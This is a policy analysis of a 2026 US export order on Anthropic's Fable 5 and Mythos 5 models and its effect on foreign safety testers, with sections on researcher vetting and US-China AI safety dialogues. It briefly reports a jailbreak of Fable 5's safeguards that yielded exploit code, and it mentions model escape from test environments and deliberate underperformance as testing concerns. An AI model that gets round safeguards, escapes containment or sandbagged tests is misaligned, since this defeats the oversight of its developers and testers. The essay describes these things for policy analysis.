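Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to approved companies and agencies in Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test their most advanced models before release.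 Compliance was voluntary, and the order explicitly avoided a licensing system.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary on Thursday to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Kessler later denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the department had evaluated the risk of the model spreading.

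In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person inside the United States. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

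Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its executives had less than 90 minutes to do so, according to NDTV's summary of *New York Times* reporting. Over the following days, managers gave staff several different explanations. More than 150 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it gave access to something comparable to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the trick had only exposed minor flaws that other models could find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, Chinese intelligence could get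 the same code from a Chinese company even with Fable 5 blocked.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government had reason to worry about what users might find next. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. But a ban on foreigners is a strange remedy for weak safeguards, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak, while better safeguards protect against misuse by both foreigners and Americans.

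The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5, the model with stronger safeguards, remained restricted. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls in the original letter, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

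Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. The order therefore seems to have strengthened safety cooperation between Anthropic and the American government at the expense of foreigners, who were cut off.

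Fortune (2026) reported speculation that some people who worry about AI risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that blocking a model just before release does nothing to slow frontier work. This seems right for a short-lived order, since Anthropic had already trained the model and the letter did not stop it from training the next one.

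### Who lost access

| Group | 12 to 25 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with US citizenship or a green card | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Anthropic's other foreign staff | Barred from both models without a licence | Mythos 5 allowed, Fable 5 still barred | No licence needed |
| Approved American organisations | Cut off when Anthropic shut the models down | Mythos 5 returning | Both models |
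| Foreign governments and testers | Barred from both models without a licence | Barred from both models without a licence | Fable 5 available, wider Mythos 5 access under discussion |
| General public | Fable 5 shut down | Fable 5 shut down | Fable 5 available |

Some of Anthropic's safety staff almost certainly lost access. The order covered every foreign employee without a green card, and Just Security reports that Anthropic cut off its foreign staff. Companies don't publish their employees' nationalities, so outsiders can't tell how many safety researchers this affected. Rozenshtein warned three days after the order that a control on the weights might bar some of the people needed to fix the problem. Anthropic still trained and tested the new filter in less than three weeks, though their absence may have slowed the work.

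Foreign government testers lost access too. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the order barred British officials from testing further without a licence. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the order took it away within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis.

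The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation kept working and tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. An independent tester in the United States who used Fable 5 as an ordinary customer lost access to it on 12 June along with everyone else.

The order could also have applied to safety groups that only used the models as tools. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that a company might make a deemed export if its software automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. A small research group with staff from six countries would have had to check every program that used Claude.

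The interruption lasted 18 days, and no one has identified a particular safety test that failed because of it. It may affect planning for longer, because a foreign institute can no longer assume that it will keep access to an American model throughout a six-month study. In September, after the order had ended, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without letting British testers examine it first (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

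### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in named countries, such as China and Russia, will get an item. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it knew of no precedent for using the second power against every foreigner in the world.

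The department also had to treat use of a model as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code.

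The government's best reply is to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If training on enough answers can reproduce some of the original model's abilities, selling those answers may amount to handing over part of the technology.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code, which people write and read, from object code, the converted version that computers run. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the fact that someone could extract the technology with great effort hasn't been enough to make something a deemed export. The comparison is a good one, though a court might give more weight to distillation if it saw proof that rivals were doing it successfully.

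The government could instead argue that some individual answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. This argument supports keeping attack code from a foreign hacker. It is a much weaker reason to stop a British official from testing whether the model refuses to write attack code, unless the safeguards are so poor that nobody can predict what the model will produce.

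Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt as published software because it was available to the general public. That argument seems weaker, since Anthropic had let the public use the software but never given anyone a copy.

The critics have the stronger reading of the existing rules, but the courts may not rule on it soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Congress could also change the law. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, but the bill had not become law by the end of June.

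Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process. Such a threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful, because few companies would risk penalties to test it. The threat also affects foreign safety testers more than most users, because they particularly want access before release, when the government is most likely to be worried about a model.

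### What a clearance would change

A clearance requirement would exclude more people than the deemed-export rule does. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, generally restricts classified information to American citizens, so a green card is not enough. Foreigners with special expertise can get limited access, but only to information that the United States could release to their own government. A British engineer might therefore qualify for some projects, but a Chinese engineer would have little chance.

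Since 2017, a government directive has also required people with security clearances to report close, continuing relationships with foreigners and private foreign travel, usually before the trip. Officials can refuse to approve some trips. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit writing on related subjects for government review before they publish it, even after they leave the job.

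These duties would affect how safety researchers share knowledge. A researcher would have to report a visit to a testing team in Beijing and perhaps get permission, much like the approvals that leading Chinese AI engineers reportedly need. A paper on testing for biological dangers might wait months for review and lose the details that another laboratory would need to repeat the test. Cleared researchers might also stop seeing foreign colleagues informally because they could have to file a form for each friendship.

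Vetting also has benefits, because testers with a security clearance can use classified information about weapons or foreign hacking methods to write more realistic tests, and can discuss the results openly with government specialists. American testing might improve while less of the knowledge reaches other countries.

No general law requires an American AI company to get security clearances for its staff just because they build or test advanced models. Employees do need clearances if their work involves classified information. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. They presumably need clearances for this work. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed in June, directs defence and intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their models, including by vetting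 staff, but it doesn't make clearances compulsory.

Before the June executive order, government officials considered a compulsory ban on foreign employees of American AI companies accessing the most advanced models, according to a report in *The Information* cited by Just Security. The industry objected, and the order did not include the ban.

### How many researchers the rules would affect

The most quoted figure, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. The share who are foreign nationals is probably well below 70%, because many immigrants have become citizens and some of the foreign-educated researchers may have been American all along. Neither companies nor the government publish a current figure on foreign nationals.

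Other measures have the same problem. IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that most people in the United States with AI doctorates or equivalent expertise were born abroad. According to a talent tracker that Just Security cites, 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had done their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The tracker's figure covers researchers worldwide, and a degree from China doesn't show a person's current nationality.

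The missing figure matters because different rules would affect different numbers of people. In a hypothetical company with 100 leading researchers, 70 were born abroad. Of those, 20 have become citizens, 20 have green cards and 30 have temporary visas. The June order would have restricted the 30 with temporary visas. A rule that required clearances for everyone would restrict 50, because the green-card holders would not qualify either. An estimate based on the 70% figure would be too high for either rule.

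### Spies in and around the companies

American AI companies have good reasons to worry about foreign intelligence services. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China's ruling party now seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology, along with buying data from commercial sellers. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), citing a *Financial Times* investigation, lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the recent cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage. American authorities have also charged a Russian with stalking staff of the data analysis software company Palantir.

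Barring foreign employees from using a model would not stop a listening device in a meeting room from picking up everyone's conversation, unless one of those employees had planted it. Such a device could be more valuable than a stolen document in some respects, because it could record the informal talk about failures and shortcuts that papers omit. Searching for devices and controlling who enters the room seem better defences than restricting model access by nationality.

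In a filing before its November stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its staff. Vetting is a sensible response to both dangers. A ban on foreign nationals would be less reliable, because an applicant with a false identity can claim to be American, and a spy can blackmail or pay an American employee.

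AI companies have tightened security without waiting for a law to require it. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the company works on its most advanced AI.

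Most of these measures restrict people by project, which is fairer than restricting them by nationality and probably guards against more kinds of spies. But they still limit contact between colleagues, so a safety researcher at Meta who can't enter the building where engineers are training a new model may learn about a problem later than before, even if they are all American.

McGuire also argues for keeping Chinese developers behind because good rules for dangerous models take time to write, and a government with a small lead will make hurried decisions for fear of losing it. He thinks a bigger lead would have made the chaos of June less likely. But he mainly wants tighter controls on chips, and he called it insane to keep Canadians from using American models while loopholes let chips reach China.

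### Vetting instead of exclusion

Just Security's July proposal is meant to protect company secrets without excluding foreigners. Each company would adopt a technology control plan, a written procedure that defence and aerospace firms already use to decide who may see which information. The checks on an employee would depend on how much damage that person could do.

Companies would do a basic check of most employees' immigration status and search for their names on government lists. Employees who use unreleased models or test models for biological, chemical, nuclear or hacking abilities would also face questions about foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would get the closest scrutiny, adapted from security clearance guidelines. Companies would monitor these employees continuously, but the employees would not need a government clearance.

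This is a better plan than a ban by nationality, but it creates a problem for safety research. The contact check comes from arms-export rules that treat regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their citizens as warning signs. A safety researcher who meets Chinese counterparts twice a year will show more of these signs than an engineer who never leaves California. If the company acts on the signs, it may take the researcher off dangerous-capability testing because of the meetings that made the researcher useful to both countries.

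A company could avoid this by approving such meetings in advance and not counting them against attendees. The proposal includes no such exception, although it asks companies to consider a person's conduct as well as their contacts.

Californian employment law also complicates vetting. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature of the investigation, get the candidate's written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments. The proposal suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and advise the company on access, or that Congress override the state's rules for a few sensitive jobs.

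Letting candidates read their vetting files would help spies, but it would also help innocent people whom investigators had confused with someone else. Many ethnically Chinese scientists already fear investigation after the China Initiative, and a secret recommendation that they can't challenge would give them more reason to avoid jobs that require vetting. An independent official who could read the file and hear an appeal would reduce this problem without showing the file to the candidate.

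A second proposal, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026), argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as its own responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. This makes economic sense because if a foreign state steals a model and uses it to attack power stations, the developer pays only a small part of the cost, so it will probably spend too little on security.

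But the June order gives reason for caution about how the government would use such control. Lutnick used one private letter, without review by other departments, to require a licence for every foreigner without a green card, including those working on safety. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies rather than open rules that apply to all. Published rules with an exemption for authorised safety testing would address much of this objection.

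Critics also worry about where excluded researchers would go. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, Simon (2026) supports tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas but argues that excluding people by nationality would shrink American research and speed up China's efforts to build its own. After the June order, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would return to China, according to Fortune. The order ended too quickly to test his prediction.

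If Marcus were right, a longer ban could shorten both the safety lag and the capability lag. Researchers who went home would take years of tacit knowledge with them, and China would gain experienced safety testers as well as engineers who know how to train leading models. That would transfer much more technology than most of the conversations the American government wanted to prevent.

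## Unofficial AI dialogues and shared model testing

American and Chinese experts have kept meeting to discuss AI safety while both governments tightened their rules. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 track-two dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the prospects for such talks as a GovAI fellow.

These dialogues could shorten the safety lag if participants teach one another techniques or persuade governments to allow more exchange. Participants mostly publish joint statements, so finding out whether they do either takes further research.

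### Who takes part

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two of the Americans involved, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other on these issues, but both fear AI could push them into a war neither intended. Both also worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for hacking or biological attacks. Serving officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion, so the group works out ideas for them. Governments can use the ideas or deny any connection with them.

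The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by the Safe AI Forum, involve more scientists. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, started them in 2023 with the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

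| Meeting | Date | Main subject | What the statement called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Coordinated research and regulation |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators or helps build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice | September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
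| Shanghai | July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Compulsory safety testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London | April 2026 | AI-enabled hacking and biological misuse | Protection of critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards on advanced models, better testing |

The statements have become more specific over time. The London statement includes a testable prediction that within a year, people outside government with very little technical skill will have some hacking abilities that only states have now.

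*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a larger conference in 2025, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, it reflects the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. Contributors include Chinese researchers such as HongJiang Zhang and Yi Zeng, who also signed IDAIS statements. A second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has sections on assessing loss of control and on secure infrastructure for testing. These documents could help a laboratory decide what to work on, but it would have to learn the methods elsewhere.

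Older nuclear dialogues now also cover AI. According to NTI, Chinese and American specialists met at the Beijing nuclear security centre in July 2026 to discuss three themes. One was the use of AI in nuclear security, including managing data and detecting intruders. The others were new types of reactor and international rules, such as norms against attacking civilian nuclear plants. Many participants came from technical institutes, and each delegation presented its own analysis, so the meeting may have been closer to ordinary technical work than most AI dialogues.

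### Where they meet

IDAIS has alternated between Europe and China and has never met in the United States, so its Chinese participants have not needed American visas. The Brookings group has also appeared in neutral places. In summer 2026, Edelman shared a stage with Xiao Qian, a Chinese member of the dialogue, at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Singapore is useful too, because Chinese participants can attend meetings there without American visas.

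Organisers also attach meetings to events that people already plan to attend. The 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ended the day before the World AI Conference opened there, so a foreign researcher could attend both with one trip and one visa. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Those who can't travel sometimes join online. Bengio took part in the Shanghai meeting remotely, according to Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*. A video link is enough to agree on the wording of a statement, but is probably much less useful for learning to run an unfamiliar test.

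Yao and Zhang, two of China's most prominent computer scientists, travelled to London in April 2026 for three days at the Royal Society despite Chinese exit controls, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Reports that private companies' AI staff needed approval to travel appeared only in May, so the trip is weak evidence of whether engineers could have gone.

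Few staff from Chinese AI companies attended the European meetings even before that. The Beijing statement's signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, and a co-founder of Stepfun, another Chinese developer, signed in Shanghai. Among the signatories at Oxford and Venice, only Zhipu's chief scientist worked for a Chinese AI company. The difference may have been due to convenience, and the numbers are tiny, but it is another reason to keep holding some meetings in China.

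People from other countries can also act as go-betweens. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements alongside leading Chinese researchers. Lam also represented Singapore at a Vancouver meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, an official group whose members include Canada, Japan, France and the European Commission. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the group met to advance the science of AI safety. Someone in Lam's position can hear from testers who rarely meet each other, although confidentiality must limit what that person can repeat.

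### Statements, policies and techniques

The statements are easy to document. Finding a policy that a government adopted because of a dialogue is much harder.

The channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is the best candidate for an official measure that unofficial dialogue helped produce. Xiao Qian had proposed something similar in May, in a list of narrow subjects on which the two countries' interests overlap, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao belongs to the Brookings dialogue, so it may have helped. However, crisis hotlines are familiar from the Cold War, and officials could easily have thought of one themselves.

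IDAIS had direct access to decision makers. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. After the Shanghai meeting, they met officials and technology executives again. This is the organisers' own account, and the officials' enthusiasm may not lead to action. Other proposals have come up repeatedly without leading to an agreement. In 2023, Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Three years later, commentators were still suggesting that the two governments discuss what developers must do before release.

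The deniability that Edelman values makes the dialogues' influence hard to trace. If an official takes an idea from a private meeting and presents it as government policy, outsiders see the policy but not where it came from. The lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence that the dialogues had no effect.

Very few dialogues are documented as having passed on techniques. The closest case is a joint seminar on AI safety at Tsinghua's College of AI in March 2026. The head of the Safe AI Forum led a delegation there for what the university describes as academic exchanges with Yao and other experts. The account doesn't mention any method that either side learned. At the Beijing dialogue two years earlier, the scientists spent part of the first day sharing their research agendas. A visitor could learn from these what another group was working on, but not necessarily how.

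The seminar offers some support for RAND's advice to begin with easier subjects and build relationships, because it took place after four dialogues and Yao had helped to found the series. But if the seminar is the main technical result of two and a half years of meetings, such dialogues spread safety techniques slowly.

The list of participants partly explains why. Only two of the 32 signatories of the Shanghai statement, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo of Stepfun, worked at companies that develop large AI models. Several others do hands-on safety research at universities or at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many of the rest were senior professors, policy experts and organisers. They are well suited to drafting a statement that governments will read, but Collins's laser study suggests that techniques spread through people who have made them work.

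Bowman and Zhu could have learned a great deal from each other over dinner and would have had no reason to announce it. But organisers have good reason to publicise technical successes when they ask for funding, and their public accounts describe none. Six months after a dialogue, organisers could ask participants whether they had changed a test or safeguard because of something they heard there. The answers would be more informative than another signed statement, and organisers could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

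Even if a laboratory adopted a test that matched a concern raised in a dialogue, that would be weak evidence that the dialogue influenced it. For example, the Beijing statement listed self-copying AI as a red line, but a Chinese laboratory that later tested for self-copying might have got the method from a published paper.

### What 13 experts thought was possible

Ahead of the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in track-two dialogues or AI safety work which subjects official talks on AI safety should cover. The former officials had taken part in government dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Each person rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

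Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, and others came from news coverage of the planned talks. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, so the list partly reflects what track-two organisers already considered worth discussing.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement under Biden, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

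When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics did best: the use of AI models to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; controls on models to prevent biological misuse; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments mostly want the same thing.

Thirteen people are too few for precise conclusions. If one of the six track-two experts had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by a third of a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Kimmel also found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and polled no former Chinese officials. The poll is therefore much better evidence of what some Americans think Beijing would accept than of what it would actually accept.

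The gap between the groups is believable, though, because people who run unofficial dialogues need to think that dialogue can work, while people who spent years negotiating with China remember the failures. The former officials' experience seems more relevant to feasibility, since Kimmel asked about government talks. The track-two group may know more about which technical subjects are urgent.

A bigger difficulty is that some of the highest-scoring topics would involve tests for dangerous abilities, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues considered harder to share with a rival. Kimmel suggests that a working group start with easy forms of information sharing before moving to technical cooperation. At first, that might mean telling the other side which kinds of misuse a company has seen, without handing over the questions it uses to test for them.

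### The official talks

Hass called the first official meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Even so, Concordia AI credits the meeting with the agreement later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk for two years.

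Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within four to eight weeks, with the aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Officials discussed AI about four months later, in September, during a round of trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency published in China Daily, called the exchanges candid and constructive.

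The summit in Washington a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

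An incident channel could still be one of the more useful ways to share safety knowledge without travel. A warning that a model has escaped its test environment, with an explanation of how, might fit on one page. The warning that reportedly prompted the Windscale filters was just as simple. The channel will be much less useful if officials save it for emergencies, because testers mostly want to know about failures that never became crises.

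A hotline also works only if the other side answers. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way if an incident were politically sensitive.

In November the talks came closer to the subject of techniques. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on the 10th that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Chinese experts had asked for something similar. In May Xiao had proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had called for both sides to share their testing methods and ways of reporting incidents. Cai also warned that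 security should not become an excuse for restricting scientific exchange or "talent mobility". Cai was criticising Washington, but the criticism also applies to Beijing's exit controls.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic guardrails but gives no details. Neither reported agreement involves sharing a safety technique.

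It isn't clear whether the promised session of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin published a column by Gilad Abiri arguing that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system. A caption in the column still gave November as the date of the session. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting since. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami.

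If the exchange on testing happens, its value will depend on who attends. Treasury and foreign ministry officials can trade written guidelines, which would help with definitions and reporting but not much else. Kimmel wants governments to ask companies, scientists and safety organisations which subjects most need the other country's involvement, and to stay closer to the track-two dialogues. That would help, especially if the two governments also let the people who run the tests attend.

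### The case that talks achieve little

Kimmel sets out several arguments that critics make against engagement. Long negotiations can suit a country that wants nothing to change, as China probably does in some areas. Both governments may want to talk without acting, because talks make them look responsible, fill out a summit document or put off binding rules. The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could have meant keeping users safe or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

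Critics can point to past agreements and talks between the United States and China that broke down. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to support hacking for commercial advantage, but the agreement didn't last and neither side could enforce it. In 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. An AI dialogue could easily be suspended for reasons unrelated to AI.

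Many Chinese commentators are just as suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), they argue that Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI. They also expect further American controls whatever the talks produce.

Delay is a serious objection to the talks if a government gives something up while it waits for a result, but the United States has given up very little so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI, but the reason he gave was preserving the American lead. Competition with China seems to have held back American safety rules more than talks with China have.

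The complaint that talks achieve little is harder to answer. The official dialogue has produced two agreements about human control of weapons and a channel for incidents that nobody has fully defined. Unofficial dialogues have produced statements and some useful contacts. Kimmel replies that the critics' points don't rule out cooperation on risks that threaten both countries, and that disputes over matters such as export controls should stay in the economic talks. This is a reasonable defense of what talks might do, but it doesn't address what they have achieved so far.

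Track-two meetings are also unlikely to leak much that would help a rival build better models, because a few dozen people spend three days together and publish what they agreed. The same features limit how much safety knowledge the meetings pass on. A private session on testing methods, with engineers present, would be more valuable but also riskier, and would need more careful vetting than a meeting that drafts a declaration.

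Even inexpensive talks can do some harm. A government could point to a well-attended dialogue as proof that safety cooperation is going well while refusing visas to the researchers who do the testing. The best safeguard is to judge dialogues by the exchanges that follow them.

### Holding models back from an ally

Shared testing of unreleased models has mostly happened between allies. Leading American developers have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the American government had tested them.

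Politico broke the story, relying on one person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

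Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff had not had access.

There were sensible reasons for the request. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may find them in American government systems, and officials would want to fix those flaws before anyone else could look for them. Every extra organisation with access also gives thieves another target. But these reasons justify only a head start of a fixed length. If the American review lasts until the release date, the British can test the model only once customers are using it, and the developer loses the chance to fix any problems they find before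 release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The change came 17 days after the request was first reported, but Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 shows that Britain had already lost some access by then.

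Unlike the June export order, this was only a request, and it applied to safety testing. It probably had little effect on the capability lag. British companies could not use Mythos 5.1 either, but the request didn't stop them from building their own models or buying older American ones. But it interrupted a working relationship between developers and experienced testers in a friendly country, and it gave the British a second reason within four months to doubt that their access would last.

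A government that hesitated to let Britain test an American model before release is very unlikely to let China do so. But joint testing doesn't have to involve secret models. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so an American and a Chinese laboratory could each run the same test on one that anyone can download. If the scores differed, the engineers could meet in Singapore, or by video if they couldn't travel, and work out which laboratory had made the mistake. The laboratories would have to leave out tests that draw on weapons information. A good first test would be whether a model deliberately underperforms, because this test reveals little secret information and is easy to get wrong.

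## How fast safety methods and capabilities have reached Chinese developers

Chinese companies have recently matched the abilities of leading American AI models within about four to eight months. They have taken much longer, sometimes more than three years, to adopt safety practices that American companies described openly. The size of this gap depends heavily on which methods one compares and whose use of a method counts as its arrival in China.

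### Dates for capabilities and safety methods

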